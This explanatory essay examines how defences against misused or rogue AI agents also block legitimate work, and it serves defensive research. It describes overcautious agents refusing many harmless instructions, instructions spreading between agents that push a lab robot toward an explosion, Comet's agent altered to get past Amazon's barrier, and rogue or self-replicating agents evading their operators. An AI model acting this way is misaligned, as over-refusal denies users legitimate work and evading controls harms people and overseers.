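An AI agent has no identity document, so its privileges depend on the status of the person or company it works for. A provider that extends a verified user's privileges to all of that user's agents takes on a new risk, because one of them might drift from its instructions or fall under an attacker's control. If the provider withholds the privileges, safeguards may stop a defensive agent as soon as it has to examine malicious code. A sensible compromise is to grant the privileges for a particular task, such as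 analysing the logs of one incident, and let them expire.

Verification can also help attackers, because anyone who steals a verified account gets its looser safeguards. This makes such accounts worth stealing, so providers have to keep monitoring verified users, and some of those users will again be refused by mistake. No access programme would have kept Hugging Face's logs on its own computers, which was the second benefit of using GLM 5.2.

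### Why Anthropic held back general releases

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He wrote in an essay that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

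The standard rises with the model's abilities because a harmful request that the classifier misses does more damage when the model is more capable. A company that released a stronger model behind the same classifier would have to either keep the threshold and accept greater harm from each miss, or lower it and refuse more legitimate users, as Anthropic had done in June. A better classifier reduces this tradeoff.

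The pause also produces false positives, because it withholds the new models from the whole public, nearly all of whom would have used them harmlessly. But it is less disruptive than a filter that fails unpredictably, because users keep the models they already have and nobody loses access halfway through an investigation.

Whether the pause helps people in Hugging Face's position depends on what Anthropic counts as an improvement. A classifier could meet a stricter standard against misuse by catching more attacks, yet still refuse as many defenders as before. If Anthropic published the refusal rates for verified security staff and for all traffic, readers would be able to see which kind of improvement it had made.

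### Websites that block agents acting for users

Besides the filters that AI companies apply to requests to their models, there are the bot filters that websites apply to visitors. These are much older than AI agents, and websites use them to block programs that copy content, buy up concert tickets or try stolen passwords. The filters check for signs such as unusually fast clicks or an IP address in a data centre. An AI agent booking a flight for its user can show the same signs.

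These filters also stop people. In 2023 Andrew Searles and colleagues had 1,400 people solve the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out. On puzzles with distorted text, people got 50 to 84 per cent right, depending on the type, while the best published bots got nearly all of them right, and faster. A website that relied on such a puzzle would turn away a larger share of people than of capable bots.

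Better detection would solve this problem only where the website and the visitor agree on which visitors are legitimate. In August 2025 Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for a large share of the world's websites, accused the AI search company Perplexity of disguising its programs to read pages whose owners had barred them. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had confused an assistant, which fetches a page because a particular person has just asked a question, with a crawler, which collects pages in bulk for its owner. Cloudflare considered the visits evasion regardless of their purpose.

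### Amazon's dispute with Perplexity

Amazon took a similar disagreement to court in November 2025, suing Perplexity over Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent that can log in to a customer's Amazon account, compare products and buy them. Amazon said that it had repeatedly asked Perplexity to keep the agent off its site, and that Comet presented itself as an ordinary Chrome browser. According to the complaint, when Amazon put up a technical barrier in August 2025, Perplexity changed Comet within a day to get past it.

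Amazon argued that outside programs that make purchases should identify themselves and respect a business's decision on whether to deal with them. It also cited concerns about the security of customers' accounts and the quality of their shopping. Perplexity answered that an agent chosen and authorised by a customer should have the same rights as the customer. It accused Amazon of wanting to keep showing people advertisements, which an agent can ignore. Amazon also has its own shopping agents, so both companies stood to gain from the positions they took.

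In March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco, Maxine Chesney, provisionally ordered Perplexity to keep Comet's agent out of customers' password-protected Amazon accounts. She found strong evidence that the agent entered these accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. An appeals court suspended the order later that month. In a 2016 case brought by Facebook, the same appeals court had ruled that users' consent alone did not allow a company to keep using their Facebook accounts after Facebook had told it to stop.

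Amazon and Perplexity hardly disputed the facts that a detector could establish. Suppose that Amazon had a perfect detector of Comet's agent, and that it blocked 1,000 visits in a day, all made on real customers' instructions. Amazon would count no false positives, while Perplexity would count 1,000 and put the detector's precision at zero. More data about the visits would not bring these figures closer, because the companies disagree about whose permission an agent needs.

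Comet's agent acts within its user's authority, but that doesn't oblige a website to let it in. A customer can authorise a friend to collect a parcel, but not to walk into the warehouse. Whether shopping through an agent is more like collecting the parcel or entering the warehouse is a matter for courts, lawmakers and contracts.

OpenAI's ChatGPT agent adds a cryptographic signature to its requests so that a website can confirm where they come from. The website could then admit some agents, limit others to looking at prices, or ask the customer to confirm a purchase. But signing also makes an agent easier to block, so its developer has a reason to sign only if websites admit a fair number of signed agents. If most websites refuse, developers of legitimate shopping agents will be tempted to make them imitate human visitors instead, and these agents will become harder to tell from programs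 that try stolen passwords.

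## Experiments on defences for AI agents

Companies that run safeguards and bot filters seldom publish both how many attacks they missed and how many legitimate users they blocked. In an experiment, researchers can send attacks and harmless requests to the same AI agents and count both kinds of error. Few have done so, and the most complete attempt took place in a simulated chemistry laboratory.

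### Vaccines for a team of seven agents

In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) staffed the laboratory with seven agents that could message one another and run code. Atlas managed the project, and Deng was the robot engineer. The agents' task was to find the best way to make certain crystalline materials in a microwave.

After the team had processed two messages, the researchers sent one agent a malicious instruction meant to make the laboratory's robot cause an explosion. They never sent it to Atlas, whose authority would have made it more influential, or to Deng, who would probably have obeyed it without passing it on, so the instruction usually had to spread through the team. Agents reworded it as they passed it on, so a filter that searched for the original wording could have missed later versions.

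The researchers tried four defences, and gave each one to every agent in the team:

- Passive instructions told the agent to beware of suspicious messages.
- Active instructions also told it to counteract the spread of malicious ones.
- A passive vaccine was a false memory of receiving a malicious request and refusing it.
- An active vaccine was a false memory of refusing such a request and then warning the other agents.

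The false memories described unrelated events, such as a request to send the laboratory's microscope to a certain address. Most medical vaccines, by contrast, protect against a particular microbe.

Peigné and colleagues ran 900 simulations, 36 for each combination of five OpenAI models and five conditions (the four defences and no defence). In a separate test of cooperation, they gave six odd but harmless instructions to each of 30 agents taken from undisturbed simulations. The table shows the averages for the five models.

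| Defence | Simulations without an explosion | Harmless instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The active vaccine reduced explosions from 42 in 180 simulations to 18, with no measurable loss of cooperation. The safety instructions prevented nearly as many explosions, but agents given them refused 39 to 48 per cent of harmless instructions, compared with 13 per cent without a defence. In terms of detection theory, the safety instructions seem mainly to have lowered the agents' threshold for suspicion, while the vaccines made them better at telling an attack from an odd request. This is probably because a worked example shows an agent what an attack looks like, whereas a general warning only gives it a reason to distrust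 people.

The averages combine widely different results from individual models. Passive instructions, active instructions and the passive vaccine each prevented every explosion with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. But agents with the vaccine followed 92 per cent of the harmless instructions, compared with 26 per cent for agents with passive instructions and 17 per cent for agents with active instructions. With GPT-4o mini, half the simulations ended in an explosion with or without the passive vaccine. Explosions were more common when GPT-3.5 Turbo had safety instructions than when it had no defence, although 36 simulations are too few to rule out chance. An operator would therefore have to test a vaccine on the model its agents use.

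The cooperation test measured whether a single agent would obey an odd instruction. It did not measure whether the team finished its chemistry, so it could have missed some of the harm. In one simulation with active vaccines, an agent called Edison believed the malicious message and sent it to Atlas. Atlas did not obey, but told a third agent, Bohr, about the reported emergency, and Bohr sent the warning back to Edison. The laboratory survived, but its agents were passing around a false alarm instead of working.

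Other researchers have adopted the term "multi-agent security tax" for the efficiency a team of agents loses because of security measures. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes this loss as an observed tradeoff, and lists achieving security at scale without it as an open problem. The vaccine results suggest that the size of the loss depends heavily on the defence. It may also depend on how the team is organised. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* examines this by comparing 13 arrangements of agents in browser, desktop and coding tasks.

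### A cure that spreads from agent to agent

Peigné and colleagues could vaccinate every agent because they controlled the whole team. A defender who controls only a few agents in a large group needs another method. In *Cowpox*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested one named after the mild disease whose virus was used in the first smallpox vaccine.

In one simulation, 128 agents chat in pairs about images. In each round, half the agents each send a partner a question and an image from their own album. A retrieval program picks the image that best fits the recent conversation, and the partner answers the question and keeps the image. The attacker plants one altered image, the "virus", which the program is very likely to pick and which makes the agents' AI model produce harmful text. That text enters the conversation and makes the program even more likely to pick the virus.

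Let *r* be the share of agents infected, β the probability that an infected agent infects its partner, and γ the probability that an infected agent recovers in a given round. The infection then spreads as follows:

d*r*/d*t* = β*r*(1 − *r*)/2 − γ*r*

The infection dies out if β is less than 2γ, so a defence has to lower β or raise γ. Otherwise, the infected share of agents settles at 1 − 2γ/β, which is three-quarters when β is 0.8 and γ is 0.1.

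Wu and colleagues gave their defence to only four of the 128 agents. Each of these Cowpox agents uses a language model to check its answers for harmful content. If it finds any, it makes a "cure", an image that the retrieval program ranks above the virus but that leads to harmless answers. The cure spreads through ordinary conversation, as the virus did. Wu and colleagues proved in a simplified mathematical model that the virus disappears if the cure converts infected agents faster than the virus converts cured ones.

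Without the Cowpox defence, 94 to 99 per cent of agents were infected at round 50, depending on the form of the attack. With four Cowpox agents, infection peaked at 55 to 78 per cent and fell to about 3 per cent or less by round 50. But the virus had already infected 84 to 92 per cent of the agents at least once by round 32, so the defence mainly cured infections rather than preventing them. Using 16 Cowpox agents lowered the peak to about 40 per cent.

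The detector that triggers the cure was mediocre. Wu and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 2.8 per cent and a miss rate of 12.5 per cent for a single check. With three checks, any of which could flag an output, the rates were 7.9 and 3.0 per cent. In both cases the two error rates and the detector's accuracy add up to 100 per cent, so the error rates are probably shares of all the outputs tested. If half of those outputs were harmless, the detector flagged 5.6 per cent of the harmless outputs with one check and 15.8 per cent with three.

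Even so, the defence hardly affected the quality of the agents' answers when no virus was present. Wu and colleagues explain that the detector makes few mistakes in total because few agents run it. The mild response probably helped too, because after a false alarm a Cowpox agent replaces one image and no agent has to stop work. A cure made from a virus image also restored most of what the original image had conveyed. Agents' answers about the cure scored 0.82 to 0.87 for shared wording with their answers about the original, on a scale from 0 to 1, while their answers about the virus scored about 0.01.

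The main harm was a loss of variety. Cowpox agents tended to send out the same one or two cures, which could make the group's conversations monotonous. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026) argues that such cures make agents' responses uniform and suppress an infection without the agents really recovering. An agent that keeps returning to one safe image may be of little use to its owner, and a test that scores answers to separate questions could easily miss the repetition.

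The cure also shares a problem with the Welchia worm, which is that it spreads to agents whose owners never asked for it. It spreads only as fast as the agents exchange messages, so it would not flood a network as Welchia did. But a faulty cure would spread in the same way as a good one, and an attacker can study either. Wu and colleagues built a new virus from a captured cure, and it spread, though it infected fewer agents than the first virus.

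### Website text that stops agents

A website's owner cannot change a visiting agent but can change what it reads. Lee, Kim and Park (2025), in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, tested whether text on a page could halt malicious agents. Their benchmark, KILLBENCH, has 550 malicious tasks, such as collecting people's personal details, and 250 benign ones. They placed the text on the second page each agent visited, so the agent always read it unless it had already refused the task.

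One text was a direct command to stop, and another was a legal warning that cited computer-crime laws. A learning algorithm produced a third, AutoGuard, by searching for wording that would lead a model to conclude its task was illegitimate. The table gives the results for agents that used OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The first column leaves out runs in which the model had already refused. The second shows the percentage fall in completed benign tasks, from the 79 per cent completed without any such text.

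| Text on the page | Malicious runs stopped | Benign tasks lost |
|---|---|---|
| Direct command | 97% | 99% |
| Legal warning | 73% | 98% |
| AutoGuard | 83% | 72% |

The columns are not strictly comparable, because a benign task counts as lost if the agent failed for any reason, while a malicious run counts as stopped only if the agent halted at once. Still, the direct command evidently did not distinguish between the two groups. It is near the end of the ROC curve where a detector flags everything. AutoGuard did somewhat better, probably because its wording makes the model assess its task instead of just obeying. A fourth text, a string of characters that an algorithm had optimised to cause refusals, stopped under 4 per cent of malicious runs on average across models but reduced the share of benign tasks completed from 79 to 48 per cent.

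Results also varied widely between models. AutoGuard stopped 98 per cent of malicious runs by a version of Grok 4.3 that could see images, but the four texts averaged only 9 per cent on Google's Gemma 4. When the malicious operator had told the agent in advance to ignore such text, AutoGuard's average fell to 16 per cent and the direct command's to 8 per cent.

An honest user has no reason to give an agent that advance instruction, so the text may stop honest agents more reliably than malicious ones whose operators have prepared them. For the website, stopping an honest agent resembles an allergy. Lee and colleagues suggest placing the text only on pages where an agent could do serious harm, such as payment or bulk-download pages. This would spare agents that are only browsing, but not legitimate shopping agents, which have to reach the payment page.

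Lee and colleagues tested benign tasks only on GPT-5.2 and ran each test once, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The loss of benign work is too large for this uncertainty to change the conclusion, and they describe selective halting as an unsolved problem.

### The immune architectures of 2026

Shen, Chang and colleagues (2026) model an agent's whole defence on the immune system in *Agent-Native Immune System*. They argue that outside filters cannot follow an agent's reasoning, so its defences should be part of the agent, and they propose six layers of defence.

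| Layer | What it copies | What it does for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware trust root | DNA integrity and repair | Proves the agent's identity with a secure chip |
| Barrier immunity | Skin and mucous membranes | Isolates the agent and checks its inputs |
| Innate defence | Cells that attack microbes in general | Applies fixed rules and known signs of attack |
| Adaptive defence | T cells, B cells and antibodies | Makes a new "vaccine" against a new attack |
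| Ecological governance | Surveillance within tissues | Audits messages and trust between agents |
| Collective immunity | Immune memory and vaccination | Shares vaccines among agents |

A vaccine in this scheme can be a written rule or a small change to the model's internal workings. One such change is a steering vector, a set of numbers that shifts the model's internal activity away from patterns associated with harmful requests. Internal changes are harder than written rules for an attacker to override through prompts, but they are also harder for an operator to inspect.

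To prevent false attacks, Shen and colleagues propose a "Thymus Simulator", which applies negative selection to vaccines. It tests each candidate vaccine on a collection of benign actions and calculates its false-positive rate, which they call the autoimmunity rate. The simulator rejects a candidate if this rate exceeds a threshold, typically 1 to 5 per cent, or if the vaccine makes the agent's reasoning noticeably less consistent with its goal. The collection of benign actions grows as the agent works.

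A threshold of 1 per cent is lenient for a busy agent. If the agent takes 1,000 legitimate actions a day, a vaccine just under the threshold could block almost ten of them. Showing that a vaccine meets a stricter threshold takes much more evidence. If it blocks none of *n* representative benign actions, there is 95 per cent confidence that its true rate of blocking such actions is below about 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the simulator would need to test about 30,000 benign actions with none blocked.

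Shen and colleagues present a blueprint and say they have not yet run large-scale experiments on the autoimmunity rate, the response speed or the time attacks take to evade a vaccine. They also acknowledge that there is no good formal method for setting the threshold. The cost rule from detection theory would be a place to start.

Sharing vaccines could spread one agent's mistake to many others. In the published procedure, an agent sends an accepted vaccine to its peers before it monitors how well the vaccine works. Each vaccine carries an expiry date and a signature, which proves where the vaccine came from but not that it is accurate. CrowdStrike's faulty file, for example, really did come from CrowdStrike. Releasing vaccines to a few agents first would fit easily into the design.

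Shen and colleagues also ask who is responsible for a false-positive "kill", a defensive action that blocks a benign operation. They call the answer ambiguous and leave the question open, though they mention formal contracts on agents' behaviour and cryptographic records as possible legal supports. Their own design makes responsibility harder to assign, because one agent may write the vaccine, a simulator may approve it, and a second company's agent may apply it. An investigator could use the vaccine's signature to trace it to its source, but would still have to decide whether to blame the source, whoever chose the threshold, or the company that let its agents accept vaccines automatically.

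*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) borrows from cell biology more broadly and uses category theory, a branch of mathematics about how structures fit together, to describe the connections between agents. The immune part of the design copies MHC molecules, which display protein fragments to T cells. Each piece of information that reaches an agent carries a label recording its origin, and the label determines what the information may influence. Content cannot raise its own level of trust, so a message on a web page gains no authority by being attributed to the agent's owner.

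Labels of this kind could also prevent some false attacks by the defence, since an odd request from the owner would keep the owner's level of trust. They would not help with a stranger's harmless agent, which has no trusted origin.

Banu also borrows a genetic circuit that responds only when two signals agree, which he compares to a rule that an agent may act only after a second, independent approval. The effect on legitimate work depends on whether the circuit controls the agent's actions or the defence's interventions. Like the voting detectors that Schrom and colleagues suggested, a defence that intervenes only when two monitors object will block less legitimate work than one that intervenes when either objects, but it will also miss more attacks.

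Banu has written working software with 1,813 tests, so his design is further along than that of Shen and colleagues. But software tests check whether a program does what its designer specified, not how often it would obstruct legitimate agents in daily use. Banu also uses "autoimmunity" to mean cascades of false statements among agents, so evidence about those cascades would not settle how often a defence obstructs legitimate agents.

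Other recent papers mostly recommend immune tolerance rather than test it. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (Reis and La Cava, 2025) recommends damping oversensitive detectors of AI misbehaviour, as the body suppresses overactive T cells, but reports no test. *Analyzing Advanced AI Systems Against Definitions of Life and Consciousness* (Alavi, Akhoundi and Kouchmeshki, 2025) reports a small test on a program that recognises handwritten digits. An overly aggressive setting quarantined all the corrupted training data but made the program perform worse.

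### Provoking a defence into attacking its own side

An attacker who cannot get past a defence may still be able to use it to cause harm. *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (Chung and Mok, 2006) describes one form of this, an "allergy attack" on programs that watch a network for worms and automatically write filters to block them. The attacker sends such a program traffic that behaves like a worm but contains parts of an ordinary request, such as one for a company's home page. The program then writes a filter that blocks everyone who makes that request.

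Despite the name, the result is closer to autoimmunity than to allergy, because the filter blocks the defender's own users. It resembles molecular mimicry, except that the attacker chooses the target.

Chung and Mok tested the attack on a research system called Autograph, using two attacking machines and three web pages as targets. To make the test harder, they gave Autograph a list of content from those pages that it must not use in a filter. At each workable combination of settings, at least eight of ten attempts still produced a harmful filter. Many of these filters would have blocked every request from Internet Explorer, then the most popular browser. The test used only the attackers' own recorded traffic, so it does not show how well the attack would work on a busy network.

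Checking each new filter against a sample of normal traffic, and discarding it if it matches, does not always stop an attacker. The attacker can target requests that nobody has made yet, such as those for a page that a news site will publish next week. The filter passes the check, then blocks real requests once the page is published. A year later, the two researchers devised more advanced attacks that such a sample could not stop. Their analysis and experiments on two other filter-writing systems indicated that these attacks would block between 10 and 100 per cent of requests to the websites of CNN, Amazon and Google.

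This is a serious problem for the Thymus Simulator, which relies on the same remedy. It compares a new vaccine with what benign agents have done so far. An attacker might provoke a vaccine against something benign agents will start doing next month, such as using a tool their developer is about to release.

Chung and Mok attributed the weakness to building filters from any feature common to suspicious traffic, without working out which features make an attack succeed. They did not test a system called Vigilante, but expected from its design that it would resist such attacks. Vigilante detects when an attacker takes control of a program, replays the attack in isolation and bases its filter on the conditions that made the takeover possible. The equivalent for AI agents would be a vaccine that blocks a harmful act, such as sending a password to a stranger, instead of the wording that happened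 to come before it.

*LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) extends the idea to the safeguards on language models. In one version of the attack, the attacker hides a short, harmless-looking text in the user's software, which then adds it to every request. A text of about 30 characters made Llama Guard 3, a filter model from Meta, block more than 97 per cent of users' requests. The user can find and remove the text by inspecting the software's configuration files. In another version, the attacker corrupts the safeguard's training examples, which such an inspection would not reveal. The paper recommends that developers test safeguards for false positives as well as missed attacks.

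The halting text that Lee and colleagues tested is newer evidence of the same weakness. They assumed that a website's owner would add the text, but many sites let visitors post reviews or comments, so a saboteur could use it to ruin 99 per cent of benign tasks. Developers can train agents to ignore commands on web pages, but then the defender's text stops working too. Lee and colleagues therefore see the text as a stopgap until websites and agents have an authenticated channel, through which an agent could check who issued a command.

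Attackers can exploit an agent's concern for safety. In the simulated laboratory, Edison believed a message claiming that terrorists had taken over the building and that the dangerous step was the way to stop them. A defence that responds to emergencies needs some way to confirm that an emergency is real, or an attacker can invent one to make it do the damage.

### Rare attacks, mixed teams and long runs

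Attacks were far more common in these experiments than they would be in ordinary work. Every simulation of the laboratory included an attack, and KILLBENCH has more than twice as many malicious tasks as benign ones. If one visit in 1,000 to a website were malicious, AutoGuard would ruin about 1,100 benign tasks for each malicious run it stopped, based on the average results for GPT-5.2. Those results include runs that the model refused by itself.

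By a similar estimate for the laboratory, if one odd instruction in 1,000 were malicious, passive instructions would cause roughly 3,300 additional refusals of harmless instructions for each explosion they prevented. A laboratory might accept that many refusals to avoid an explosion, but an office whose agents risked only a mistaken invoice would not. If the measured results held, the active vaccine would prevent slightly more explosions with no additional refusals.

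The groups of agents were also unusually uniform. All 128 agents in the Cowpox simulation used one model, as did all seven in each run of the laboratory. Companies often combine agents from several developers, and a vaccine that protects most of them may not protect the one that controls the robot. Agents built on different models might also mistake one another's warnings for attacks. A company also cannot plant a protective memory in an agent that belongs to a customer or a stranger.

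None of the experiments lasted long. A laboratory simulation ended when there was an explosion, when the agents stopped sending messages, or when it reached a fixed limit, and the Cowpox simulations ran for at most 128 rounds of chat. The laboratory vaccine was each agent's first memory, and an agent that works for months might discard it to make room for newer ones. Similarly, when Wu and colleagues gave agents smaller albums, the agents lost the cure sooner and became vulnerable again.

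The harm to legitimate work could also grow over time, because a memory that helps an agent recognise attacks this month may lead it to refuse a new kind of request next year. The laboratory experiment used models from 2024, and developers have since replaced them with far more capable ones. A longer experiment with current models could measure how much chemistry the team completes and whether vaccinated agents become more suspicious with each false warning.

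## Scenario studies of AI sent against rogue AI

Testing AI that hunts rogue AI across the open internet would require releasing a rogue AI there, so researchers have used written analysis, role-playing exercises and informal debate instead.

### Digital vermin and hunter/killer AI

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), RAND physical scientist Michael Vermeer considered an extreme case in which a rogue AI has spread around the world and threatens human well-being and the survival of the US government. He examined three responses that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice: specialised AI tools, a global internet shutdown and an electromagnetic pulse. He left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre.

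Vermeer described two kinds of AI tool, both with little or no freedom to choose their own goals. "Digital vermin", an idea he credits to his colleague Edward Geist, would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. Criminals already secretly use other people's computers in a similar way to mine cryptocurrency, but the vermin's calculations would be useless. The vermin would have to break into computers and rewrite themselves to survive there. Ideally they would also carry a kill switch so that people could remove them afterwards. Vermeer thought the switch might be optional, because stopping the rogue could matter more than cleaning up, and the rogue might find the switch and use it.

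Vermin do not have to recognise the rogue, because they take computing resources from every program on the machine. If a computer divides its processor time equally among running programs, and is running only one copy of the rogue and a hospital booking system, adding 98 vermin would cut each program's share from 50 per cent to 1 per cent. The harm to the booking system would be immunopathology, and if the vermin spread further than the rogue, they would also cause it on machines the rogue never reached.

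Hunter/killer AI would search for copies of the rogue and delete them. It would have to break into computers and defeat an adaptable opponent, while staying under human control or reliably sharing human aims. Vermeer doubted that it could defeat the rogue and also meet this last requirement. A tightly restricted hunter might lose to an unrestricted rogue, while one with as much independence as the rogue might become a second rogue. The hunter's main advantage would be computing power, because a government could give it whole data centres, while the rogue would probably have to steal processing time from scattered machines.

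Unlike vermin, a hunter can be autoimmune in the strict sense, because it has to decide which programs to delete. Vermeer warned of loss of control, unintended consequences and weaknesses that the rogue could exploit, but he did not discuss how a hunter would tell the rogue from legitimate AI. Telling them apart would be especially hard if the rogue began as a widely used open-weight model. Thousands of companies might be running identical files, so a hunter that searched for those files would delete the companies' copies too. It would have to judge programs by their behaviour instead, and a rogue can imitate legitimate behaviour.

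In *How to kill a rogue AI*, Keating (2026) compared such tools to the cane toads that Australia introduced in the 1930s. The toads did little to control the beetles they were supposed to eat, but killed many other species. Unlike a toad, a program can have a kill switch. However, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Axios, 2026) reported that researchers did not yet know whether people could stop an AI system designed to evade them. A defensive AI that had learned to evade a rogue AI's countermeasures might also evade its own operators.

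### Comparison with an internet shutdown or a nuclear pulse

Vermeer considered three ways to shut down the internet. The most practical was to disable the root servers of the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run these servers, and nine of them are based in the United States. Most lookups would probably fail within about a day, but a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

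Another method would be to make the largest network companies withdraw the routes that data follow, but many of these companies are outside the United States. Physically disconnecting the internet would be harder still, since it has more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables. Any shutdown would disrupt banking, public safety and other essential services. It would only contain the rogue AI, and people would then have to remove it without using the internet to coordinate.

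Nuclear warheads exploded in space would create an electromagnetic pulse, sending damaging voltage surges through electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimated that one explosion would produce a strong enough pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Many computers might still survive indoors, since a metal-clad building without windows reduces the field inside about tenfold. The power grid is more exposed, and people would need it to fight whatever remained of the rogue AI. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

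| Option | Effect on the rogue | Main harm to others | Must it recognise the rogue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital vermin | Takes its processing power | Slows other programs on the same machines | No |
| Hunter/killer AI | Deletes its copies | Deletes legitimate programs by mistake, or goes rogue | Yes |
| Internet shutdown | Hinders spread and coordination | Disrupts essential services | No |
| Electromagnetic pulse | Damages its hardware or power supply | Damages power grids and risks nuclear war | No |

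Vermeer judged the AI tools more likely to work and less destructive than the other two options, but highly speculative. Nate Soares, an AI researcher who broadly agreed with the paper's conclusions, told Vox that he was even more sceptical about using AI to keep AI in check. Of the four options in the table, only hunter/killer AI could in principle spare legitimate systems. The others would harm them even if the defender knew exactly where the rogue AI was.

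Vermeer suggested combining the options, for example by sending AI tools first and then shutting down the internet to limit the rogue AI's spread. But a shutdown would also cut the tools off from the data centres that gave them their advantage. If a tool was deleting legitimate programs by mistake, its operators might be unable to send it a correction, as happened with McAfee's faulty update in 2010.

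### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND has also examined how officials might choose among such responses. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. Vermeer co-wrote *Infinite Potential*, so the exercise and his paper are not fully independent.

Current or former US government officials filled 17 of the four groups' 50 places, and analysts from RAND and other organisations filled the other 33. One group had a single official among its 12 members, while another consisted entirely of officials. In each two-hour session, a facilitator played the National Security Advisor and the participants played senior members of the National Security Council, who had to assess a crisis and recommend a response to the president.

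In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks were occurring around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading worldwide and had begun to take over factories. The agents did not communicate, and their motives were unknown.

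The participants' choices in the first turn depended on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter or pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. They could hardly mobilise against China while seeking its close cooperation.

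They therefore looked for "no-regret" measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. Hugging Face's experience in July 2026 supports part of this approach, since the company shut out its intruder before contacting OpenAI, whose models were responsible.

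In the second turn, all four groups wanted to counterattack but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. In all four exercises, participants doubted that the government could carry out a wide shutdown of connected machines. They wanted to know which systems were most at risk and how to shut down only those.

### How poor attribution endangers innocent systems

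Attribution can fail in two ways, and either can lead a defender to attack the innocent. The first is blaming the wrong attacker. A committee might put the probability that China is responsible at 50 per cent, a rogue AI at 30 per cent and terrorists at 20 per cent. If it then acted against China as the most likely suspect, it would have an even chance of attacking an innocent country.

The second is to name the right attacker without knowing which machines it is using. The participants had this problem in the second turn, when they knew that rogue agents were responsible but had no reliable way to find all the infected systems. The problem is worse when the attacker works through hijacked computers, because a counterattack then hits the computers' owners. In the scenario, the weapons included other people's vehicles and drones.

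Suppose that the evidence points to 20 data centres, and the rogue is running in five of them. A government that cannot tell which five may isolate all 20, including 15 healthy ones. If a day's analysis cleared 12 of the healthy centres, isolating the other eight would disconnect only three healthy ones. Calling this measure "no-regret" is therefore misleading, because although it is suitable against any attacker, it would harm the customers of healthy data centres.

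Fear of another attack makes such mistakes more likely. Smith and colleagues found that participants chose more aggressive and disruptive measures because they were unsure whether more attacks would follow. The cost rule from detection theory may justify this, but it also means that officials are most willing to disconnect suspects when they know least about them.

Members of the public would know even less. Some participants suggested that civilians might have to destroy machines that could pose a risk. Others objected that vigilantes could wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery. The two groups that discussed public messaging disagreed about what to ask civilians to do.

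### A forum debate about defensive agents

In early 2026, a writer using the name Egg Syntax described a smaller but possibly nearer threat in *Personality Self-Replicators*, a post on the online forum LessWrong. The post concerns agents like those built with OpenClaw, a free program that connects an AI model to tools. A set of text files, about 50 kilobytes in total, makes each of these agents distinctive. To replicate, an agent only has to copy its files to a rented server, install OpenClaw there and start sending requests to a commercial model. It does not have to steal the model, which may be more than a million times as large as the files.

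Egg Syntax expected such agents to cause the kind of harm computer viruses cause, including scams, spam and wasted computing power, rather than a catastrophe. But copies that spread well would leave more copies, and any change to the text files would act as a mutation. Hosting companies, model providers and payment services could each cut the agents off, though all three would struggle to tell acceptable agents from unacceptable ones.

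One commenter saw some good news in this, arguing that since anyone can start a self-replicating agent, adding an "immune system" of defensive agents "shouldn't be hard". This confuses starting an agent with giving it the power to stop others. Copying 50 kilobytes of text gives a defender no access to the server where a rogue is running. The defender would have to break in or persuade the hosting company to act.

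The defender also has to find the rogue. Another commenter pointed out that the defender could not read other agents' files and would have to judge them by their behaviour, much as immune cells look for markers on the surfaces of other cells. Hosting companies and model providers are best placed to see this behaviour, but signs of replication, such as automatically renting servers and opening accounts, also occur in legitimate work. A third commenter, who runs an identity service for agents, reported that suspicious agents mostly used new accounts. Account age could therefore be a useful clue, although honest newcomers also have new accounts.

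Egg Syntax's main objection to the proposal was that the body recognises immune cells and integrates them into its systems, a privilege that pathogens lack. This is a strong argument against AI defenders that volunteers release on their own. Killer T cells can inspect other cells only because those cells display fragments of the proteins inside them, and an AI agent has no similar access to the files on a stranger's server.

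Agents can gain privilege after they are created, however. Another participant replied that people could fund the defenders and give them resources while denying both to hostile agents. Vermeer's hunters would have this advantage if a government gave them data centres. A hosting company could go further and let defensive agents inspect its servers. But it could simply install a defender on each server, so the defenders would not need to replicate. Replication would be most useful on machines whose owners had not agreed to the defence, where the defender would be an intruder, as the Welchia worm was.

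Egg Syntax then suggested that trusted organisations could sign defensive agents cryptographically, so that model providers and security companies would know not to shut them down. Each signature would expire after a fixed period, when the agent would shut itself down. The signatures could protect defensive agents from one another and from other defences, but would not show that their targets were rogue. Expiry limits the damage from an agent that goes wrong, though it is safer for providers to refuse service to an expired agent than to rely on it to stop itself.

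### Defenders that compete and mutate

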